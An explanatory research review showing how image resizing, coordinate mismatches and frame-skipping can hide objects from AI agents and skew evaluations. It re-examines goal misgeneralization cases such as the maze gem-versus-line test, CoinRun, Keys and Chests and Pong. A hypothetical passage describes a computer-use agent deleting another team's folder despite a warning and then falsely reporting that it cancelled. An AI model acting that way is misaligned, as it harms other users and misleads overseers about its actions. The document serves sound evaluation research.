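A later comparison suggests that such details affect performance. IRIS, a system by Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), encodes each 64×64 frame as 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, which reduces the frame from 98,304 bits to 144. DIAMOND, which Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) present in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, generates the pixels directly. In the game Asterix, the frames that IRIS generated sometimes showed an enemy as a reward and then as an enemy again, while DIAMOND's frames stayed consistent. Across 26 Atari games, agents trained in DIAMOND averaged 1.46 and agents trained in IRIS averaged 1.05, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The two systems differ in other ways, so better detail may explain only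 part of the gap.

### Size limits in current vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, add a resizing step that often runs on the provider's servers. Claude processes an image in patches of 28×28 pixels, each counting as one token, and Anthropic limits both the number of patches and the length of the longer side. OpenAI uses patches of 32×32 pixels for many of its models and lets developers choose a level of detail.

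The table shows the image size that different models receive from a 4K (3840×2160 pixel) screenshot. The Claude sizes come from Anthropic, and the GPT sizes follow from OpenAI's published rules. The last column gives the resulting height of letters that are 12 pixels tall in the original.

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1456×819 | 4.6 pixels |
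| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576×1449 | 8.1 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, default | 2048×1152 | 6.4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512×288 | 1.6 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840×2160 | 12 pixels |

Google's *Media resolution* guide for the Gemini models specifies tokens per image instead of pixels. Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest, which Google recommends for computer use. A video frame uses 70 by default.

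Image size limits can be hard to anticipate. An A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels is within the older Claude models' limit of 1,568 pixels per side, but it needs too many patches, so the system shrinks it to 924×1307 (Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*). OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000×6000 image that GPT-5.6 rejects at "original" detail but accepts at "high" detail. If a researcher changed the setting to avoid the error, the model would receive about one fourteenth of the pixels.

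Resizing can also confound comparisons between models. If an older model ignores a warning in a 4K screenshot and a newer one follows it, the newer model may be more careful, or only the newer model may have received legible text. An experimenter can separate these explanations by shrinking every image to a size that all the models accept unchanged.

In Anthropic's tests, click accuracy fell significantly when screenshots exceeded the size limits, and below 960×540 the images lost too much detail for the model to identify small elements reliably. For Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots at 1920×1080 gave meaningfully better results than at 1280×720. Clicks on large and medium-sized buttons were reliable at all recommended sizes, so most of the difficulty was with small targets. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen shrinks to about 5 pixels at 1280×720 and fills roughly 3% of one of Claude's patches.

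Anthropic also found that clicks were more accurate when the written instruction came before the screenshot. The pixels are the same in either order, so the improvement cannot come from restoring lost information. This suggests that some clicks miss because the information is in the image but is hard for the model to use.

### Clicks in the wrong place

Shrinking an image also changes the coordinates of everything in it. Claude gives positions in the shrunken image, and the harness must convert them back before it moves the mouse. Suppose a screen measures 1920×1080 and Claude receives a screenshot shrunk to 1456×819. A button at (1600, 900) on the screen appears at about (1213, 683) in the screenshot. If Claude locates the button correctly but the harness skips the conversion, the click lands 387 pixels too far left and 217 too high.

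According to Google's *Computer use* guide, Gemini models instead place each click on a 1000×1000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the developer's code converts its position to pixels. Orgo, which provides virtual computers for AI agents, gives the example of code that assumes a width of 1024 pixels on a screen that is 1280 wide. Every click falls 20% short, so a click meant for a button at 1200 lands near 960. No error message appears, and the agent seems to be "confidently clicking the wrong thing".

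In May 2026, Anthropic identified mismatched coordinates as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. At the time, its tool shrank large screenshots without notice. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* guide describes an August 2026 version that rejects them with an error, so the developer has to resize them. For other images, silent shrinking is still the default, although developers can choose to receive an error instead. Results from the older tool are worth rechecking if they depend on where an agent clicked.

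### How a lost detail can look like intent

In a hypothetical test of whether an agent respects warnings, the user asks it to free up disk space, and the dialog for deleting a folder says in small print, "Other teams still use these files." The evaluator can easily read this on a 4K monitor, but an older Claude model would receive the letters at less than 5 pixels tall after resizing. If the model clicks "Delete", the evaluator may record that it put the task ahead of other people's interests, when it may not have been able to read the warning.

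A misplaced click can look worse. Suppose the agent does read the warning and writes that it will press "Cancel", but the harness fails to convert the coordinates and the click lands on "Delete". The agent then appears to have said one thing and done another. Google's tool attaches a stated intent to each action, which makes the contradiction easier to notice. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, so the agent might also falsely tell the user that it had cancelled the deletion. The transcript would then resemble deliberate deception.

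As in the corridor example, repeating the test would only make the evaluator more confident. Moving the buttons would be more informative. An agent that wants to delete the folder should click the "Delete" button in its new position, while a scaling error shifts every click by the same proportion.

Sometimes the missing item was never in the screenshot. Anthropic gives the example of drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the captured part of the browser. The agent appears to fail at a simple task, but it "can't see the menu". This loss occurs in the raw observation, before any resizing, so a sharper image would not fix it.

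Many agents can now zoom in on part of the screen. The current version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude do this at full resolution by default, whereas developers had to enable the feature in the previous version. Zooming can recover detail that resizing removed, because it uses the original screen. It also makes the evaluator's inference harder. An agent that deleted the folder without zooming was arguably careless if the warning appeared as a blurred strip of text, but it had no reason to zoom there if the warning had vanished from the screenshot.

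## Did the maze agent prefer yellow, or could it not see the red line?

In the maze experiment, preprocessing could erase either of the two objects the agent had to choose between. Later researchers measured how often this happened, then repeated the test with both objects visible. The results show how much of the original conclusion depended on these erasures.

### The original test

In an earlier variant, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. That variant set a visual cue against a position. To isolate one kind of ambiguity, they let the goal appear anywhere in the second variant, so the agent had to rely on what the goal looked like.

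During training, each maze contained a yellow diagonal line. The maze's layout, size and background texture varied between episodes, as did the line's position. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the line, which ended the episode, and no other reward. Training lasted 200 million steps.

In the test mazes, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line replaced the yellow one. As noted earlier, the agent reached the gem in 89% of the counted runs, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The researchers concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape, and that this was goal misgeneralization if its designers wanted it to collect lines. They also reported that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights.)

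This reading was plausible because, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek note, colour is directly present in the pixel values, while a network has to learn to detect shape. An earlier version of the test, with different objects, also had the same result. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow gem. When it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it "almost always" went to the star. Neither object is a thin line, so the fault described below probably affects this result less. But the post gives no count, and nobody seems to have measured how often the star was visible.

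### Objects that disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began by running the original code with the original settings. After experimenting with it, they noticed that objects were missing from the agent's 64×64 image. In a random sample of 100 levels, the line appeared in the agent's image roughly 50% of the time and the gem roughly 80%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the finding that the agent prefers the yellow gem "relatively weak" because "half the time, the agent does not even see the red line". The same fault would have removed the yellow line from about half of the training mazes, which is why they suspect that the agent learned the wall-following routine mentioned earlier.

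Even a visible object covered only one to four pixels. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, and two or three pixels make it hard to tell a diagonal line from a gem. The pipeline therefore probably removed much of the shape information as well as whole objects, though neither paper draws this conclusion. If so, the agent had little chance to learn in training that its goal was a line, and it might choose by colour even if the same network would have used shape in sharper images.

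The original artwork had smaller faults too. The gem and the yellow line were slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. These faults are unlikely to have produced the result, since if anything they should have made the gem look less like the training object and the red line look more like it.

### How much could invisibility explain?

Neither paper estimates how often an agent with no preference would have reached the gem. The visibility rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose such an agent heads for whichever object it can see, and is equally likely to reach either one if it sees both or neither. Let v_gem and v_line be the two visibility rates, and let *b* be the share of levels in which both objects are visible. Then:

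P(gem) = (v_gem − b) + ½ · [1 − (v_gem − b) − (v_line − b)] = ½ + (v_gem − v_line)/2

The first term covers levels in which only the gem is visible, and the second covers those in which both or neither are. Because *b* cancels out, it makes no difference whether the two objects tend to disappear in the same levels. With the measured rates, the result is

P(gem) = 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.65

Invisibility alone would therefore make an indifferent agent seem to favour the gem by nearly two to one, but it would not produce 89%. If the researchers counted 102 runs, the agent reached the gem in about 91 of them, while an indifferent agent would be expected to reach it in 66. The difference is about five standard deviations, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. Visibility could explain the whole result only if the gap between the two rates were 78 percentage points instead of 30.

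The same method gives the expected results for agents that do have a preference:

| What the agent does when it sees both objects | Gem share if both are always visible | Gem share at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the line | 0% | 40–50% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 65% |
| Always goes to the gem | 100% | 80–90% |

The results are ranges because the measured rates only place *b* between 30% and 50%. The gap between the top and bottom rows equals *b*, since the three agents behave differently only when both objects are visible. So perhaps only 30 to 50 of the 102 runs that Langosco and colleagues reported contained evidence about preference. The observed 89% fits the bottom row best.

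However, the original result fits equally well with an agent that goes to the gem when it sees it, never responds to red lines, and otherwise wanders until it meets one of the objects. If this agent sees the gem in 80% of runs and is equally likely to meet either object in the rest, it reaches the gem in 80% + 20%/2 = 90% of runs, however often the line is visible. We therefore can't tell from the original result whether the agent preferred the gem to the red line or failed to register the line as a possible goal.

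The visibility rates in these calculations are approximate, and with a sample of 100 levels, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The calculations also assume that an agent without a preference would approach any object it could see, which may not be true of a red object that never appeared in training.

The 65% baseline for an indifferent agent may also be too low. Langosco and colleagues left out runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, but they mention no such rule for runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line. If they kept those runs, even an agent that wanted the line would have reached the gem first in them. The gem would have had to block the line in about 69% of the counted runs to raise the baseline from 65% to 89%. That seems too high, but a smaller share could still have raised it by several percentage points.

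### Repeating the test with visible objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the maze without these faults. They redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colours, with each colour channel set to 0 or 255, so that a yellow gem and a yellow line had exactly the same colour. Every maze was 5×5 squares and filled the whole image, so each square was about 13 pixels wide in the agent view and the shapes were visible. They also removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the only route to the other, and ended the episode when the agent reached either object.

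A training run now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. This made it practical to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

The first experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then ran on the same 1,000 new levels. Average episode length measured whether the agent could still navigate competently, and its preference for an object was measured as the share of runs in which it reached that object first.

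An agent that wants only one object will still sometimes step on the other by accident. To find out how often, the researchers tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated stepping on one object first 80% of the time, not 100%, as a full preference.

When offered a yellow gem and a red line that was always visible, most agents navigated competently and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as competent but had no preference. The main behaviour in the original experiment therefore did not depend on the line disappearing.

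The explanation looked weaker once the researchers changed the colour of the line. When they tested the same 100 agents with a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. An experimenter who had used only a green line might have reported that many agents generalised by shape. With a blue line, the agents favoured the gem, but some navigated much less well.

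### Which colour channel did the agent use?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute these differences to how the images encode colour. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only one of them, and the training task does not determine which.

To simplify the test, the researchers replaced the textures with a black background and trained 100 new agents. On black, a yellow object is visible only in the red and green channels, and a pure red, green or blue line is visible only in the channel of its own color. The table shows what an agent could detect if it relied on only one channel.

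| Objects in the test | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Both objects | Gem only |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem only | Both objects |
| Red line, green line | Red line only | Green line only |

In the original choice between a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that used only the green channel would go to the gem because nothing else in that channel looked like a goal. Its choice would not be evidence that it prioritised colour over shape.

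For this agent, the red line is an obscured signal rather than a removed one, so checking that both objects appear in the image would catch the fault in the original experiment but not this one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the explanation by comparing two choices each agent made. If an agent prefers a green line to a red one, it probably relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they had expected.

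Other results fit the explanation. With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between the red line and the green line, though many had no strong preference and may have used both channels. The results for a red line against a yellow gem also became much closer to those for a green line against a yellow gem.

The researchers attribute the earlier difference between red and green lines to the background textures, which contain unequal amounts of the three colours and so make objects easier to detect in some channels than in others. Agents trained on uniform grey backgrounds, where the lines were visible in all three channels, didn't show the difference either, but they lost more of their ability to navigate.

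The colour channel cannot fully explain the agents' preferences. An agent that used only the green channel and ignored shape would detect a green line and a yellow gem equally well, so it should have no preference between them. But many agents preferred the green line in the textured mazes, so they must have used some other difference between the objects, probably shape. It seems likely that the channel often determined which objects an agent treated as possible goals, and that shape influenced its choice when there was more than one.

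Agent-8894, an agent in the black mazes named after its random seed, supports this idea. It preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. If it had relied only on the green channel, it would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to detect the line shape and also favoured green, though less strongly.

### How much depended on the random seed?

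To study unusual agents, the researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has high values in all three color channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. The researchers then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

One of these pairs, a white gem and a yellow line, is a useful test of the original conclusion. The gem had the training object's colour, while the line had its shape and matched its colour in two of the three channels. If agents generally put colour before shape, most of them should have chosen the gem. Only one of the 512, Agent-439, strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly competent. The preference for colour that Langosco and colleagues found therefore did not extend to this combination of colours, even though the agents were learning much the same task.

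Some of the other outliers seemed to ignore part of the image. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had been trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 performed worse than random movement when both lines were visible in only one channel. Agent-2505 was competent in every setting and had no colour preference.

Agent-6406 appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so slight that the researchers considered them a statistical artefact. With 512 agents and 11 tests, a few strange patterns will occur by chance. A strong preference measured over 1,000 levels is much harder to explain that way.

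These differences between seeds limit what a test of one agent can show. When the line was green, changing the seed could reverse the preference. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with several seeds, and most of the 100 agents in the repeated experiment behaved the same way when the line was red. But testing a handful of seeds could easily miss a pattern that occurs in one agent out of 500.

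### Two results that remain hard to explain

If the colour-channel explanation is right, agents trained to reach a red line on a black background should have no arbitrary choice between channels, because the line is visible in only one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 such agents and expected no goal misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between those that pursued the line and those that pursued the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

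An agent that used only the red channel would receive the same signal from a yellow line as from the red line it was trained on, so it would have no reason to choose the gem. The agents that pursued the gem must therefore have responded in some way to the green component of the yellow line.

In a related test, these agents chose between a red line and a blue or green one. Some reached the red line first in more than 80% of runs and stepped on the other line less often than an agent would by accident, which suggests that they were avoiding it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek speculate that the agents may have perceived blue and green lines as walls. If the green in a yellow line had the same effect, some agents might have avoided that line too, but this is a guess.

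Some agents trained on a yellow line reached an object in an average of 38 steps when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers do not know how these agents did it. The result shows that an agent can learn to search efficiently without seeing its target, as they suspected the agent in the original maze had done, so reaching an object quickly does not prove that the agent saw it.

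### What survives of the original conclusion?

Agents trained to reach a yellow line still usually choose a yellow gem over a red line when both objects are clearly visible. If the designers wanted the agents to reach lines, this is still goal misgeneralization. It also meets the stricter definition from Shah and colleagues if a little more training would teach the agents to reach red lines. That is plausible in the repaired maze, where the line is always in the agent view.

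The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because an indifferent agent would have scored about 65%, not 50%, and more than half of the runs may have contained no useful comparison. A better analysis of the original data would count only the runs where both objects appeared in the agent view.

The claim that the agent generalised by colour rather than shape needs the most revision. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute only part of the behaviour to the colour encoding, and acknowledge that their simplified maze may not have been varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalisations. They still expect more complex vision-based agents to show preferences between colour and shape, but their results make it unsafe to infer a general preference for colour from a single pair of objects. Langosco and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

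The closest later comparison, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, points in the opposite direction, with shape generally influencing the agents' choices more than colour. Researchers trained the agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue diamonds, then tested them on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The software drew every grid square at the same size in the agent's image, so an object's position did not affect whether it was visible.

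The researchers attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network, to classify objects by shape. Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so their result is less likely to reflect a general bias of such networks towards colour. This makes the tiny objects and the choice of colours more plausible explanations.

The newer experiment is not a direct replication. It used a different network and maze, had no yellow objects, and ran each training sequence with only one random seed. There were also exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Both agents had the same network design and training colour, so whether colour or shape mattered more depended on which shape the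 researchers chose.

Black objects were a special case because the maze walls were also black. Agents trained to reach them generalised by shape instead of colour. The colour was present in every image, but it did little to distinguish the goal from its surroundings. An experimenter who tested only black objects could have wrongly concluded that agents generally ignore colour.

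## Do other well-known cases of wrongly learned goals survive the same check?

The choice between the yellow gem and the red line is one of several standard demonstrations of wrongly learned goals. In the others, an agent also seemed to ignore an object that mattered, so we should check whether that object was in the agent view.

Experimenters have rarely measured directly whether the object is still visible after preprocessing, but other evidence can help. Preprocessing removes the same information whatever the agent's goal, so if a second agent receives the same kind of images and reliably goes to the object wherever it lies, the images must usually show it. The table sorts the cases by how good the evidence is.

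| Case | Neglected object | Was it in the agent view? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Shown |
| Cheese maze | Cheese | Partly shown: present in many mazes, share unknown |
| Shield gridworld | Apples | Shown |
| Keys and Chests | Chests | Untested |
| Pong, agents given object positions | Ball | Shown |
| Pong, agents given images | Ball | Partly shown |

### CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach, and the agent generally ignored it.

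An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would collect a coin that it treated as invisible. Even the agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts.

This is evidence that the coin was visible, because the agents would have collected real and invisible coins equally often if preprocessing had always erased the real ones. The argument is exact only if the baseline came from the same agents in the same levels, which the paper does not specify. The result also suggests that the agents did not ignore the coin completely.

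A second result is more convincing evidence that the agents could see the coin. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000), the agents missed it far less often in the same test. This small change could hardly have helped so much if the coin had been missing from most of the images. It seems unlikely that agents unable to see the coin learned to search each level for it, because searching would only have delayed the reward in the other 98% of levels.

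Shah and colleagues obtained a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. Their agent then collected the coin wherever it lay. They show this in videos and give no count, but the result also suggests that CoinRun meets their stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, because agents can learn the intended goal after a modest change in training.

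In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the trained network of an agent that received 64×64 colour images, the same size as in the maze experiment. They found a feature, a weighted combination of the network's internal channels, that responded strongly to coins. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background briefly raised the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level from 95% to 98%. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

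Their agent played the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version that Langosco and colleagues modified. But when experimenters moved the coin, this agent also ran past it. Its training images had shown coins only at the end of a level, so the feature may respond less well to coins elsewhere. In that case the coin signal would be obscured rather than removed.

Hilton and colleagues ran a clearer visibility test on the buzzsaws that the agent has to dodge. The agent normally failed 0.37% of levels because of buzzsaws, but this rose to 32.20% when the researchers made them invisible. The normal images must therefore have contained enough information to avoid nearly all of them. Hiding the coin would be less informative in the original levels, where an agent can reach it just by running to the right.

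Langosco and colleagues also examined their agents' critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Taken alone, this result is equally consistent with agents that could not see the coin and agents that did not value it. It supports the claim about goals only because the other experiments indicate that the coin was visible.

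The researchers also checked which substitute goal the agent had learned. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. This favours "move right" over "go to the wall", and the comparison does not depend on whether the agent could see the coin.

### The cheese maze

In the cheese maze, the agent kept going to the upper right corner after the experimenters moved the cheese elsewhere. This case deserves more suspicion than CoinRun because it used nearly the same maze and the same small images as the gem experiment.

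Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, explain that padding surrounds the smaller mazes, so the squares in these mazes are as tiny in the agent's view as those in the largest mazes. Nobody seems to have counted how often the cheese is still visible after the image is shrunk. If it fills about as much of its square as the gem did, it might be visible in roughly 80% of levels, but this is a guess.

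Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within an upper-right region, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, though they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This suggests that they could often see the cheese, but it is weaker evidence than the CoinRun result because an agent that had learned to search a larger area would also have improved.

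Mini and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They examined one of these networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They found that in 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network, activity tracked the cheese's position.

To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. They then checked the network's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The swap changed that move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

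The network could not have tracked the cheese unless the cheese was in its images. The agent trained with cheese in a fixed corner received the same kind of images, so many of those must have shown the cheese too. But that agent had much less reason to learn to detect cheese, because going to the corner always worked. The 11 channels are therefore evidence about the pipeline the two agents shared, but not about what that agent's network had learned.

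The visibility rate also remains unknown. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes from three measures of distance. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for path length. They take this as a sign that being visually close to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it.

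None of the tested features recorded whether the cheese appeared in the 64×64 image. The cheese may therefore have disappeared from the image in some of the mazes where the agent passed it by. Adding this feature to the analysis would show how many.

In another experiment, the researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity and then subtracted that change. The agent often acted as if the cheese was not there, although it was still in the image. An agent whose image had lost the cheese would look the same to someone watching the maze, so behaviour alone can't show whether the cheese is in the image.

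### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. They concluded that it had learned to value keys for their own sake.

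The agent could evidently see at least some keys, because it was occasionally distracted by the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. When this happened, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

There is no comparable evidence for chests. The researchers don't report how large keys and chests were in the agent view or how often each was visible. The agent did open chests during training, but it could have found some of them while searching for keys. If shrinking the image erased chests more often than keys, an agent that valued only chests might still pick up every key it passed while looking for them. The conclusion may well be right, since an agent trained where keys are scarce has good reason to seek them, but it would be much better supported with a count of the keys and chests visible in a sample of test levels.

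A similar demonstration by Shah and colleagues includes the control that Keys and Chests lacks. In their gridworld, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. After all the monsters were gone, an agent trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting many shields, while one trained in 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples. The apples must therefore have been in the agent view, and the difference in behavior came from training.

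### Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer controls the agent's opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that agents trained on Pong relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6%.

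The agents that learned from images scored an average of 16.4 in the normal game, compared with 14.6 for a human. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents did no better than random play. The unfamiliar image could have caused part of this drop, so Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a later study of this and other games, reports that changing the opponent's behaviour also makes agents play worse.

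Other researchers had suspected this shortcut earlier. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against two different opponents in a custom version of Pong. One opponent always tracked the ball, and the other moved randomly while the ball was travelling away from it. The paper suggests that agents trained against the first opponent used its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

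The ball may have been missing from some of the agents' images. Delfosse and colleagues note that it flickers on the screen and suggest that agents may have followed the paddle because it was more reliable. If so, the agents were responding sensibly to incomplete images. But the researchers don't report testing this, and the near-perfect correlation between the paddle and the ball could lead agents to follow the paddle even if the ball were always visible.

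Their other agents help separate the two explanations. Instead of images, these agents received a list of objects and their positions, which software read from the console's memory. Resizing and grey conversion could not have hidden the ball from them, yet they also based their moves on the opponent's paddle. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list and retrained the agents, the agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible on the screen. The list therefore contained enough information about the ball, so the first agents had not needed to rely on the paddle.

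The evidence is less direct for the agents that learned from images. Delfosse and colleagues mapped the image areas that influenced these agents' decisions, and the maps highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes another Pong agent whose map centred entirely on the ball after the agent had played a winning shot. The ball therefore seems to have been visible to these networks at least some of the time. The maps do not show how the agents used the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues point out that their own maps wrongly suggested the agents were playing for the right reasons.

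Shrinking alone probably did not erase the ball. As calculated earlier, any object at least two rows tall leaves some trace when the standard pipeline shrinks an Atari screen. Flicker combined with skipped frames is a more plausible cause, but none of these studies reports how often the ball appears in the agent's views.

Comparisons with people don't fill this gap either. Blüml and colleagues had 128 people play 15 Atari games and a modified version of each, and found that people adapted to the changes far better than the agents did. But the participants presumably played on the ordinary game screen, so their success doesn't show that the processed images contained enough information. Having people play from the processed images would be a fairer comparison.

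The group's newest paper, *JAXtari*, also leaves the question open. Delfosse and colleagues again found that many agents played worse when the game changed. However, their rebuilt games let researchers edit how objects are drawn, so researchers could train one agent with a flickering ball and another with a steady one, and compare how much each relies on the paddle.

### Have researchers revised any other claims?

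Among these demonstrations, researchers have revised the published interpretation of only the choice between the gem and the line because of preprocessing. There may be similar revisions elsewhere in the literature. The lack of other revisions here is only weak evidence that the remaining claims are sound, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the fault only after rerunning the original code, and no one appears to have made a similar check for the chests or the ball.

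## What does skipping frames hide?

Frame-skipping may have hidden the flickering ball from some Pong agents, and it definitely hid the lasers that aliens shoot at the player in Space Invaders, another Atari game. Mnih and colleagues noticed this problem in an early version of the standard pipeline and changed the pipeline for Space Invaders.

### Why agents skip frames

With a frame-skip of *k*, the software repeats each action for *k* frames and gives the agent one observation at the end. Mnih and colleagues did this so the agent could play roughly *k* times as many games in about the same time, since running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action.

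Skipping can also make learning easier. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that skipping shortens the task's effective horizon, meaning fewer decisions separate an action from its consequences. In some Atari games, agents have scored higher when they skipped as many as 180 frames, or three seconds of play. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) also reports a significant improvement from a skip of 4. The agents in that study read the console's memory instead of the screen, so the improvement did not depend on how objects looked.

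A long skip limits what an agent can do as well as what it can see. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) notes that a skip of 30 makes an agent perform disastrously in Breakout, where the player has to bounce a ball off a paddle. The agent can change its action only twice a second, so if it misses the ball, it may have seen it and been trying to hit it but been unable to adjust in time.

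### The invisible lasers

Mnih and colleagues used a skip of 4 for six of their seven games. In Space Invaders, they found that a skip of 4 made the lasers invisible "because of the period at which they blink", so they used a skip of 3. No other setting differed between the games.

Enemy lasers in Space Invaders blink because of the console's limited hardware. According to *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, they appear on the screen only every second frame. A person watching 60 frames a second can still see them, but an agent that receives only the frames without lasers cannot. A viewer who didn't know this could easily conclude that the agent was indifferent to being shot.

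The 2015 version of the system went back to a skip of 4 for every game and added the merging step described earlier, which keeps the larger value of each pixel from two successive frames. In the blog post *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, danieltakeshi (2016) points out that these frames are consecutive in the original game, not among the frames left after skipping. This matters because a laser that blinks every second frame is always in one of two neighbouring frames, but can be missing from two frames that are four apart.

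### A rule for blinking objects

Suppose a game draws an object only on frames 0, *p*, 2*p* and so on, and the agent sees every *k*-th frame without any merging, starting from frame *j*. The agent's *n*-th observation after the first is frame *j* + *nk*, which contains the object only if that frame number is a multiple of *p*.

Let *g* be the greatest common divisor of *k* and *p*. As *n* increases, the remainder of *nk* after division by *p* takes every multiple of *g* below *p* once, then repeats. There are *p*/*g* of these remainders, so:

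- if *j* is a multiple of *g*, the object appears in a share *g*/*p* of the observations;
- otherwise, the object never appears.

The table applies this rule to several combinations. The phase is the position of the agent's first frame in the blink cycle.

| Object drawn every | Agent sees every | *g* | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd frame | 4th frame | 2 | Always or never, depending on the phase |
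| 2nd frame | 3rd frame | 1 | Half of the observations |
| 2nd frame | 5th frame | 1 | Half of the observations |
| 3rd frame | 4th frame | 1 | One third of the observations |
| 4th frame | 4th frame | 4 | Always in one phase, never in the other three |

With a skip of 3, the Space Invaders lasers appear in every other observation, so a stack of four images contains each laser twice while it is on the screen. That may be enough for the network to infer the laser's direction. Castro mentions that earlier Atari research used a skip of 5. Because 5 is odd, it would also have shown the lasers half the time, and the change to 4 introduced the fault.

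Averaged over all phases, the visibility rate is 1/*p*, whatever the skip. A rate of 50% could therefore mean that the object appears in half of the observations in every episode, or that it appears in every observation in half of the episodes and never in the rest. A stack of recent images helps only in the first case.

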